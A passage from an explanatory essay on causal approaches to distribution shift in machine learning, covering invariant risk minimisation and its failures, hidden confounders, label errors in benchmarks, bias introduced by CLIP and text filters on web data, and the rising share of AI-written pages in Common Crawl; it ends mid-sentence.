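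If the shift has known limits, a compromise can have a lower maximum error than either predictor. Giving the advert a weight of one half in the original equation produces an error of 1 + (*s* − ½)². For any *s* between 0 and 1, this is at most 1.25, whereas the other two predictors' errors can each reach 2. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) generalize this idea in *Anchor regression*. They note that predictions from causal parameters can be too conservative to be useful, and interpolate between ordinary regression and a causal estimate.

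*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves that a predictor built on a stable set of features is optimal against an adversary who can choose almost any distribution that preserves the relation between those features and the target. But *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that when the adversary is more restricted, using the whole stable set is not always best.

### Searching for relations that hold everywhere

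Developers seldom know which features are causes. The economist Trygve Haavelmo observed in 1943 that a target's relation to its causes stays the same when other things change. More recent methods use this reasoning in reverse, looking for relations that stay the same across environments and treating them as possibly causal.

Invariant causal prediction, which Bühlmann reviews, tests every subset of the features. A subset passes if the target's distribution, given those features, appears to be the same in all the training environments. The method then keeps only the features that belong to every passing subset. If the test has a 5% error rate and the environments don't act directly on the target, there is at least a 95% chance that all the selected features are true causes. Because the method is this strict, it may select very few features. If the environments don't differ, every subset passes,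 including the empty one, so the method selects no features. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, and 20 features give more than a million.

That approach cannot work on photographs, whose features are pixels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore train a network to construct the features. In their first example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another. This difference, which pooling the pictures would hide, suggests that pasture is an unreliable clue for recognizing cows.

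They illustrate the principle with a cause *x*₁, a target *y* and an effect *x*₂:

$$x_1 = \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \quad y = x_1 + \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \quad x_2 = y + \text{noise}(1)$$

The brackets give the variance of each noise term, and *σ*² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table shows the coefficients that ordinary regression would produce in each environment.

| Features used | Coefficient | *σ*² = 10 | *σ*² = 20 |
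|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Effect only | *x*₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | *x*₁ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both | *x*₂ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. A predictor that uses the effect is more accurate on the training data, but its error can grow without limit if someone intervenes on *x*₂.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training rule. It looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier *w* on top of it is the best possible in every training environment:

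$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

Here *R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*. Because this problem is very hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

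In this version, Φ outputs the prediction directly, and *w* is a number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

### How invariant risk minimisation fails

The penalty can accept predictors that the original condition would reject. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a label of 1 or −1 and two clues, the shape and colour of a digit. The shape points to the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour points to the wrong label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, but 90% in the test. The table gives half the average squared error.

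| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, simplified condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicts zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The original condition makes the predictor ignore colour, but the simplified one lets it use colour even more than ordinary training does, so the resulting predictor does worst of the three trained predictors when the colours reverse. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments. Finite samples add a further problem, because a truly stable relation will look slightly different in each sample.

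*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many environments IRM needs. When the data are a linear function of the hidden features, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions along which the unstable features vary. For example, if backgrounds vary in 200 independent ways, IRM needs at least 201 environments. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features. When the function is nonlinear, a predictor can satisfy IRM's penalty almost perfectly and look stable in training, yet behave like an ordinary model in environments far from those it was trained on. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy falls almost to zero.

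Tests on images have been disappointing too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four developers of IRM, compared training methods on seven image datasets. Carefully implemented ordinary training did at least as well as the specialised methods. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists average accuracies across five of these datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM. IRM was ahead on wildlife-camera pictures, with 47.6% against 46.1%, but the margins of error overlapped.

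Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute such results to conditions that developers cannot check. A model will work in new environments if it is optimal in the training environments and its representation contains only stable information, but developers can't confirm the second condition from a few training environments. Training a model to meet that condition can also remove information it needs. For instance, if horses appear only in one country's pictures, a penalty on differences between countries may discourage the network from representing horses.

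### Sixteen tests on tables

Tables of personal data suit causal predictors better than photographs do, because each column has a meaning and researchers can ask whether it causes the target. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, asked this about the columns in 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is naturally divided into groups, such as hospitals or states, so they could train models on some groups and test them on another.

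They consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influenced the target and the reverse was hard to argue. The wider "arguably causal" group also included features that plausibly influenced the target or might be both cause and effect. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The wider group had 17 features, including obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also follow from insulin treatment. Six features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal, which means diabetes contributes to them.

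For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt tuned many types of model and kept the one that did best on held-out data from the training groups. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causal features, both on the training groups and on a new group. Their accuracy also fell no further from the training groups to the new one. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new group. IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features, and automatic searches for causes either failed to run or found nothing better than the researchers' own selection.

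The result is strongest against predictors built on a short list of features that are certain to be causes. For predicting deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, so the comparison partly reflected how much information each predictor had. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same sets of features on a selection of the tasks. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the new groups.

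| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |

With XGBoost, adding plausible causes raised accuracy by almost seven points, and adding the remaining features raised it by only another 0.3. With the neural network and Group DRO, the remaining features slightly reduced accuracy. A developer who kept every plausible cause could therefore have dropped the other features with little or no loss of accuracy.

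Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the minimax result, but they argue that its premises are unrealistic for data like theirs and that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods do better. The causal predictor's advantage is in the worst case, and each of their tasks tests only one shift, which may not be the worst. In their own simulations, causal features did best only after a strong shift.

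### Were the causes stable?

Machlanski and colleagues reply that many of the supposedly causal features had unstable relations to the target. They looked at three datasets with especially large gaps between the two kinds of predictor. When the target was income, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relation to income changed considerably between groups. The same was true of age when the target was public health insurance. Many non-causal features had relations to the target that hardly changed.

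In this reply, Machlanski and colleagues drop the premise that the mechanism is fixed, at least for the features that Nastl and Hardt selected. They conclude that either those features were not true causes or hidden variables distorted their effects. They also drop the premise that the shift is large, because stable non-causal features place these datasets near the top of the boat table, where using all the features works best.

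The diagnosis is plausible, but it makes causal predictors less useful in practice. If a failure always shows that the chosen features were not the real causes, developers need a way to identify the real causes beforehand. Machlanski and colleagues criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before selecting features. But a developer who can measure each feature's stability could select features on that basis, without knowing which are causes.

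### Hidden confounders that change

Reddy and colleagues blame causes that are missing from the data. This gives up the premise that the features include all the causes. If a missing cause influences both the features and the target, and its distribution changes, the shift also acts directly on the target. With a hidden confounder *U*, the relation between features and target in environment *e* is

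$$P_e(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, u)\, P_e(u \mid X)$$

The mechanism *P*(*Y* | *X*, *u*) can stay fixed while the weights *P*(*u* | *X*) change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that households with a certain income receive food stamps with probability 0.6 under generous local policies and 0.2 under strict ones. Suppose the policies also affect incomes. If 75% of these households live under generous policies in the training states, their overall probability of receiving food stamps there is 0.5. In a state where 25% do, it is 0.3. A model that learned the causal effect of income perfectly would still make the wrong prediction.

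A feature that indicates the policy would help, even if it has no effect on food stamps. One such feature might be whether a household receives some other local benefit. Discarding it because it isn't a cause would remove the only available evidence about *U*. Non-causal features can therefore improve predictions in new places, but only if their relation to the hidden cause still holds there. The polished advert is similarly evidence of the owner's care, but relying on it becomes harmful once *s* falls below one half.

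In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the target rose with *x* within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. IRM made a similar error. Adding summaries of each environment, such as the average of *x*, corrected the direction, and adding a feature related to the hidden confounder improved the predictions further. Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend learning relations specific to each environment instead of one for all of them. In their ICLR 2026 slides, a plain neural network reaches 80.89% accuracy outside the training environments, compared with 65.48% for IRM.

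Their evidence that hidden confounders shift in real data is weaker. They estimate how much information the environment *E* carries about the features and the target, but the estimates break a rule of arithmetic for such quantities:

$$I(X;E) + I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y)$$

Each side is the total information that the environment carries about *X* and *Y* together, so the two should be equal. For food stamps, the published estimates add up to 2.23 on the left and 0.16 on the right. The error seems to be in *I*(*Y*;*E* | *X*), the change in the relation between features and target. Its published value is 2.118, but the other three estimates imply about 0.05.

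Their main theorem relies on two inequalities that, by the same rule, can both hold only if they are equalities, so it covers a special case and not hidden confounding in general. The explanation still holds because it needs only the weighted average above.

### Pixels, words and missing environments

Foundation models learn from raw data such as pixels, rather than from columns labelled "length" or "income". Arjovsky and colleagues call it awkward to assume a meaningful causal graph among pixels, and Bing and colleagues show that invariance can't reveal the variables behind them. Bing and colleagues suppose that hidden causes *Z* produce both the picture and the target, and that the training environments include interventions on every one of these causes. The best predictor across environments is then unique, but its internal variables are not. If a network encodes the causes as Ψ(*Z*) for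 any invertible function Ψ, the next layer can undo the encoding and make the same predictions. The predictions are equally reliable either way, but the ambiguity matters to someone who wants to check that one component stands for the hull and another for the water.

For many pictures, a more basic difficulty is that a predictor limited to causes would have no features to use. If a boat's actual class is a cause of its photograph, as in the anticausal graphs for label noise, the picture contains none of the causes of that class. Developers can still look for features whose relation to the class is stable, such as the shape of the hull. This is consistent with the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, in which stable features may be either causes or effects of the label. But the premise of a fixed mechanism then has to cover how boats produce pictures of hulls, and somebody has to decide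 which parts of that process will stay fixed.

A language model predicts each word from the ones before it. The writer's purpose influences both, so it is a hidden confounder, and its distribution differs between a medical forum and a collection of novels. A model that infers the kind of page from its text can adjust its predictions to match. This adjustment resembles the environment-specific relations of Reddy and colleagues more than a single relation that holds everywhere, and ordinary training already rewards it.

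IRM would also need to know which environment each example came from, and web data rarely have suitable labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) summarises ZIN, a method that uses auxiliary information about the examples to learn how to divide them into environments during training. A web page's date or language could be used as this information if backgrounds vary with it.

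Varied data may make a special training method unnecessary. According to Vuong and colleagues, a model that is optimal in the training environments will also work elsewhere if those environments cover every combination of stable and unstable features. A web collection comes closer to that coverage than a dataset from four or six sources, but it will still contain few images of boats in winter storage. More data alone also did not narrow CLIP's gap on CounterAnimal.

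### Must robust agents learn causal models?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a sufficiently robust system must have causal knowledge. This is the converse of the claim that causal knowledge makes a system robust. An "agent" here is anything that makes a decision from observations, including a classifier. Its regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible.

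Their first theorem concerns an agent that makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on other variables. In almost all cases, the agent's decisions under all these changes are enough to reconstruct the complete causal graph, with its probabilities, for everything that affects the score. The second theorem allows the agent some regret. The reconstruction is then approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

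The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of a disease is above one half, and that we want to find out how common the doctor thinks the disease is. We tell the doctor that an intervention has given the disease to a randomly chosen share *q* of patients and ask for a decision. If the doctor starts treating when *q* passes 37.5%, the usual probability *p* satisfies

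$$0.375 + 0.625\,p = 0.5$$

and must be 0.2. Repeating the procedure after an intervention on smoking would reveal how smoking affects the disease. With enough such questions, decisions about treatment reveal the whole graph.

The theorems apply only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, although it may be told which intervention has occurred. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of classification but not of driving a car. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction on decisions. They also expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to reveal less of the causal graph, so a classifier that works in five countries needn't contain a causal model of photography. They say that interventions don't naturally represent selection bias, a kind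 of shift that is common in web data.

In these theorems, "learning" a causal model means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as one. The proofs don't show that the agent stores such a model or uses one to decide. An agent that looked up the best decision for every possible shift in a table would also satisfy the theorems.

The result doesn't support limiting a predictor to causes. A doctor who understands how paracetamol affects fever can still use fever as a clue by allowing for the drug, whereas the minimax predictor doesn't use fever at all. Information that a shift has occurred, and about what it did, makes effects usable again. In this sense, Richens and Everitt's agent resembles the models in Nastl and Hardt's tests that used every feature, except that it also has information about what has changed.

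For web data, the most useful consequence is that no training method can guarantee reliability under all shifts in pictures or labels if a developer has only pictures and labels from one source and makes no further assumptions. Such a guarantee would reveal whether the label causes the picture or the picture causes the label, and a developer generally can't determine this from pictures and labels alone.

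### Balancing fairness, privacy and robustness

In a 2025 position paper, Binkyte and colleagues argue more broadly that causality is essential for balancing the goals of trustworthy machine learning. Removing features that reveal race, for example, may make a model fairer but less accurate. They argue that a causal graph helps separate legitimate influences from discriminatory ones. Records of reoffending depend partly on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, so a model of how those records are produced could correct for the patrols without discarding all the information that correlates with race.

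Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, make this argument more precise. They describe each goal of trustworthy AI as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same under certain changes. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as age changes, robustness when the environment changes, and privacy when one person's data is added or removed. Goals conflict when one requires a model to ignore information that another requires it to use. They say statistical methods may be enough for one goal and a limited set of changes, but meeting several goals at once requires knowing which relations are spurious and which are stable.

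The evidence offered for this argument is a simulation of hospital readmissions. Age affects the risk of readmission through laboratory results, which the model is allowed to use, and through insurance type, which it is not. The records also contain marks that vary by hospital and are unrelated to health. One method uses the causal graph to drop the forbidden and non-causal variables. It did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but this was nearly guaranteed because its model never sees insurance type. On these measures, a model scores higher if it is insensitive to insurance type, conceals it, and bases its predictions on approved features.

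The test of robustness was fairer, because the researchers ran it on a hospital that was absent from training. On that hospital, the graph-based method did worse than one that used only partial causal knowledge and trained on several hospitals. Binkyte and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept with a single, deliberately clear example.

Describing goals as demands for stability is useful even without the stronger claim, because it makes developers state which changes a model should ignore, as the definition of a spurious correlation does. A graph can then show that two goals conflict over the same path, but not whether using that path is fair, and Binkyte and colleagues accept that some of these disagreements are about values. The simulation also doesn't show that causal knowledge is necessary, since a developer told to leave out insurance type and the hospitals' marks could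 have built the same model.

Both position papers cite Richens and Everitt to support the link between causality and robustness. Richens and Everitt prove that very robust agents have causal knowledge, but this doesn't imply that adding some causal knowledge makes a model robust. They also prove a result that goes from causal knowledge to robustness, but it requires an accurate causal model that includes all common causes. The food stamp example shows what can happen when a common cause is missing.

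Binkyte and colleagues consider a complete causal graph impractical for foundation models. They recommend indirect methods, such as training on varied environments, adding edited examples, and penalising changes in a model's output when only an irrelevant detail of the input changes. They warn that a model trained with these methods can still rely on a spurious correlation if it is the same in every training environment. For example, if people in every country photograph boats mainly on water, dividing the pictures by country will not reveal that water is a spurious cue for boats.

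## How web-scraped data differ from curated data

Causal methods depend on several facts about how data arose. For example, dividing boat photographs by country requires knowing where each one came from, information that scraped photographs rarely include. The designers of a curated dataset can record such facts while they collect and label the examples, but someone who scrapes the web has to reconstruct or guess them afterwards.

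| What causal methods need | Curated data | Web-scraped data | Partial substitute on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known sampling rule | Designers choose what to include | People post what they like, and crawlers and filters keep part of it | Random draws from a web archive's index |
| A known labelling process | Annotators follow written instructions | Sellers, bloggers and software write text for their own purposes | The website and the part of the page that held the text |
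| A trusted clean subset | Experts can check a sample | None | A small sample checked by hand |
| Environment labels | Each record can list its hospital, camera or country | Usually missing | Domain name, language, server location, date |
| Recorded confounders | Designers can measure them | Mostly missing | Attributes guessed by a model |
| New data by intervention | Designers can relabel examples or take new photographs | Nobody can rerun the original posting | Edited pictures, rewritten captions, randomised filters |

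### Sampling, labelling and checking

A photograph reaches a web dataset only if somebody posts it, a crawler finds it, the link still works at download time and a filter keeps it. Developers usually know only the filter's rule. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) tried to download about 40 billion image–caption pairs listed in Common Crawl and obtained about 16.8 billion. Many of the other images had presumably moved or disappeared, and we have no reason to expect such losses to be random.

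An archive's index reveals part of the selection process. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled websites from Common Crawl and then pages within each website, so they knew every page's probability of selection. These probabilities allow the same inverse weighting that corrects clicks and ratings, but weighting can't correct for pages that never reached the archive. Correcting for those pages would require the crawler's record of the links it skipped and random samples from the websites that include private and deleted uploads.

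The labelling process is harder to reconstruct because there is no record of who or what wrote each caption, or why. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of a million popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had uninformative words such as "blank". Many website owners also write alt text to attract search engines. The resulting errors have little to do with how hard a picture is to recognise, so a noise model designed for annotators doesn't describe them. Developers can still ask people to label a random sample again. The uploader has already supplied one label, so two new annotators per picture might be enough to identify the transition matrix, but only if all three make their mistakes independently.

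Checking a small random sample by hand gives a good estimate of the overall error rate. If 20% of captions are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of that, whether the collection holds a million image-caption pairs or a billion. But if 1% of the images show birds, the sample will contain only about ten of them, too few to estimate the error rate for bird captions. Measuring errors that depend on the example therefore requires a separate sample from each group that matters.

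### Environments and confounders

Domain names, languages and dates can serve as imperfect substitutes for environment labels. Hong and colleagues looked up the server locations of about 200,000 websites and found a country for 95.7% of them, but a website's server may be in a different country from its publisher, as when a Kenyan newspaper rents a server in Virginia. They also searched the Internet Archive for the first recorded date of a million image addresses and found one for only 22.7%. Even that date shows only that the image existed by then. According to InfoCom's *Pew* (2026), a Greek news report on a Pew Research Center study, only about 10 to 15% of the study's English-language pages had a detectable publication date after ChatGPT's launch, and these pages were not a random sample of the web.

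A domain name can also be the wrong kind of environment. Invariant causal prediction requires that environments don't directly affect the target, but a birdwatching website largely determines what its photographs show. The place and time of each photograph, stored by the camera and kept by the website, would be a better choice.

Confounders are usually missing too, and guessing them works less well than one might expect. In the earlier boat example, 82% of the pictures with water had the label "boat", and adjusting for location gave the correct figure under intervention, 50%. Suppose the locations are missing and a model guesses them correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background. Adjusting for the guesses gives

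$$0.5 \times 0.878 + 0.5 \times 0.654 \approx 0.77$$

The two inner figures are the shares of "boat" labels among water pictures guessed to be coastal and among those guessed to be inland. The adjustment removes only about a sixth of the bias. Even if the guesses are right 95% of the time, the result is 63%. A model that guesses "coast" because the picture contains water would do even worse, since its errors would depend on the background.

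Image datasets contain little information about the people in them either, so Hong and colleagues had to use guesses of this kind for gender, age and race. They call the groups in their results "imputed".

Developers can replace some of these records with interventions, such as editing a background, rewriting a caption or training the same model on two versions of a dataset. But they can't randomly assign photographers to the coast or find out what people would have posted under another website's rules. Researchers who scrape a search engine's pages also can't randomly swap its results, although the company that runs it can.

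### Curated does not mean clean

Curated datasets with known errors are more common than curated datasets without errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten standard test sets. They used a model's predictions to flag suspicious examples and showed each one to five paid workers, except in the two largest sets, where they showed only a random sample. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, which happened for about half of the examples reviewed.

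| Test set | Content | Estimated wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54 |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09 |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35 |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 1.54 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90 |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83 |
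| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85 |
| QuickDraw | Quick drawings | 10.12 |

The average error rate of 3.3% is a minimum, because the workers saw only examples that the model had flagged. When experts examined ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged, they judged 16% of the labels wrong, which raises the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. More than half of these extra errors involved pictures that showed two classes, such as a hamster in a cup. The labels for these pictures are more incomplete than false, like a caption that mentions only some of what a picture shows.

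Datasets used to make language models safe have similar problems. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found and corrected errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels in 11 datasets of comments and conversations, built from collections such as Civil Comments and Anthropic's red-team data. An error rate of this size matters most when one class is rare. If 1% of conversations were unsafe and annotators got 6% of all labels wrong at random, about 86% of the conversations labelled "unsafe" would actually be safe.

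These figures matter for methods that rely on a trusted subset, because errors in the checked labels carry over into any transition matrix computed from them. The remedy is to record each annotator's answer, but many datasets publish only the final label, which hides disagreements.

### How test errors can reverse a ranking

Wrong labels in a test set can change how models rank, because some models learn the annotators' mistakes. If the wrong labels were unrelated to what models predict, they would lower all scores but usually keep the ranking the same. In an invented example, model A is right on 80% of correctly labelled pictures and model B on 75%. On mislabelled pictures, A gives the wrong recorded label 50% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, while B gives the wrong recorded label 20% of the time and the correct one 60%.

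| Share of test labels that are wrong | A, recorded labels | B, recorded labels | A, corrected labels | B, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.5 | 72.3 | 77.5 | 74.3 |
| 20% | 74.0 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

Model A scores higher than model B on the recorded labels at any error rate, but B is the better model once more than about 14% of the labels are wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues found this pattern among 34 ImageNet classifiers. On the mislabelled pictures that had a clear correct label, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the recorded labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. These pictures made up only 2.9% of the test set, so correcting them hardly changed the overall ranking. When Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled pictures until the share reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the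 corrected labels. Many web datasets have more errors than that, including Clothing1M, where an estimated 38% of labels are wrong.

Part of the reversal may come from how the study found label errors. For ImageNet, it flagged pictures where a ResNet-50's prediction differed from the recorded label, and counted a picture as correctable when people preferred the prediction. This favours networks that behave like ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second. The CounterAnimal groups had a similar bias towards the model used to choose them. Checking a random sample of test pictures, regardless of any model's predictions, would remove this bias.

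### Filtering changes what the data represent

Developers often respond to noisy web data by scoring every pair with CLIP and discarding those whose picture and caption seem not to match. This removes wrong captions, but the score also depends on the language, the style and the subject:

correct caption → score ← language of the caption

Suppose half of the pairs in a collection have English captions, and 80% of the captions in every language are correct. A filter keeps 60% of the correct English captions and 10% of the wrong ones, but only 20% of the correct captions in other languages and 5% of the wrong ones. The filter reduces noise, cutting the share of wrong captions from 20% to about 4%, but it also creates a selection bias, raising the share of English captions from 50% to about 75%.

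DataComp (Gadre et al.) is a competition that makes it possible to measure the benefits of filtering. It fixes the training code and the amount of training and lets participants choose which image-text pairs to keep from a common pool, whereas ordinary competitions fix the data and let participants improve the model. Each resulting CLIP model is tested on 38 classification and retrieval tasks. The competition has four sizes, with pools from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. In causal terms, choosing the data is an intervention, and the fixed training code removes the confounding by budget and model size that distorts comparisons between released models.

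The table shows results for the largest pool, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 0.723 | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| English captions with a high CLIP score (the rule behind LAION-2B) | 1.3 billion | 0.755 | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| Highest 30% of CLIP scores | 3.8 billion | 0.764 | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| Highest 30% of CLIP scores, and pictures similar to ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 0.792 | 0.608 | 0.663 |

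Discarding almost nine tenths of the pool improved every score. Smaller random subsets did no better than the whole pool, so the benefit came from which pairs the filter kept. The best filter depends on the test, however. The last filter selects pictures that resemble ImageNet's training pictures, which helps on ImageNet, while the LAION-2B rule did best on retrieval. On a pool a tenth of the size, keeping captions that mention ImageNet's class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 10 points and lowered the retrieval score by almost 7.

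In a more recent entry, *Quality over Quantity*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) combined many filters. They removed duplicates from the smallest pool and checked for blurred pictures, rare languages, vague captions and objects named in the caption but missing from the picture. Each check labels a pair as keep or discard, or gives no label, and a statistical model weights the labels. Their system, EcoDatum, kept 3.5 million of the 12.8 million pairs and averaged 0.182 over the 38 tests, the highest score on the leaderboard. That was 28% above their chosen baseline, a set of simple rules that scored 0.142, but about 5% above filtering by CLIP score alone, which had already reached 0.173. Without filtering, the score was 0.132.

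Xu and colleagues tuned the votes on a small set, with COCO pairs as the clean examples and random or mismatched pairs from the web pool as the noisy ones. COCO is also one of the 38 tests, so the tuning may favour pairs that resemble COCO. The tuning also treats every difference between COCO and the web as a defect, including differences in subject and language.

### Whose pictures and texts filters remove

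Hong and colleagues examined which image-text pairs pass the CLIP filter when it keeps the highest-scoring 30% of DataComp's smallest pool. English captions passed 48% of the time, which would raise their share from about 36% of the pool to about 57% of the filtered data. Pairs from websites in Western countries generally passed more often than others, and stock photographs passed most often. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words.

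In a sample of pictures with a single face, a commercial face classifier labelled 42% more faces male than female before CLIP filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of what was already scarce. This may happen because CLIP gives high scores to image-text pairs like those it was trained on, in which case a model trained on the filtered data would inherit the gaps in CLIP's training data. Outsiders can't check this explanation because OpenAI has not released that data.

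Hong and colleagues are careful not to claim that a person's group causes the exclusion. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites with good alt text:

group ← website → quality of alt text → score

A decisive experiment is easier to run on a filter than on most web processes, because a filter is a program that anyone can run on as many edited image-caption pairs as they like. A researcher can change "his husband" to "his wife" in a caption, edit the picture to match, and compute the score again with everything else unchanged.

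Text filters also select for traits other than quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studied a common method that trains a classifier to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages, then keeps the pages that look most like the trusted set. Stricter filtering generally improved small language models' answers to school science questions. But in most cases the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the trusted documents, sometimes worse than models trained on unfiltered data.

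The explanation lies in what the classifier measures. An ideal classifier ranks a document *x* by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

so it favours documents that are unusual on the web as well as typical of the trusted set. With invented numbers:

| Kind of document | Share of trusted set | Share of web pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook answers | 20% | 1% | 20 |
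| News articles | 60% | 39% | 1.5 |
| Forum posts | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |

A filter that keeps the top 1% of pages would keep only textbook answers, although most trusted documents are news articles. Sampling pages in proportion to the ratio would reproduce the trusted mixture of 20, 60 and 20%. Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on such a sample predict the trusted documents better than models trained on the filtered pages, but do worse on tests, which resemble the trusted documents that are rarest on the web.

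Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied which people text filters affect. They ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, including a list of sexual words that developers used to build the C4 collection. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. These figures don't show how much text about each group the filters remove. For example, if the filters flagged 1% of the sentences about one group and 50% of those about another, and the word list flagged all of these, its rate would be 100% for both groups.

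Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The sample contained extra cases where automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text may differ.

Developers could make the selection reversible by keeping a random 5% of the rejected examples and giving each a weight of 20. A strict threshold leaves no rejected examples to reweight. Developers could also inspect the random sample to see what the filter removes. The weighting would add some noise, because each wrong caption in the sample would also count 20 times.

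### Pages written by AI

The transition matrix and related methods treat the errors in a dataset as fixed before training begins. This becomes less accurate as models generate more web content, because each model then affects the data used to train later models.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the two years before that. It varies widely:

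| Kind of page | Share with AI text, August 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8 |
| No English | 17.0 |
| .com websites | 29.5 |
| .edu websites | 6.1 |
| .gov websites | 5.8 |
| Most central websites, by links from other sites | 11.6 |
| Least central websites | 27.5 |

The estimate is itself an exercise in correcting noisy labels, since AI detectors make mistakes. Visokay and colleagues assumed that almost no pages were AI-written before 2022, so any page from that period that a detector flagged was a false alarm. The old pages work like anchor points and supply one row of the detector's transition matrix. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages but 28.5% of old bilingual pages, so a single error rate for all pages would have been badly wrong. The other row, the probability of detecting AI text, came from test collections with known authorship and was about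 72.5% for fully AI-written English. If the detector flagged 27% of English-only pages, the corrected share would be

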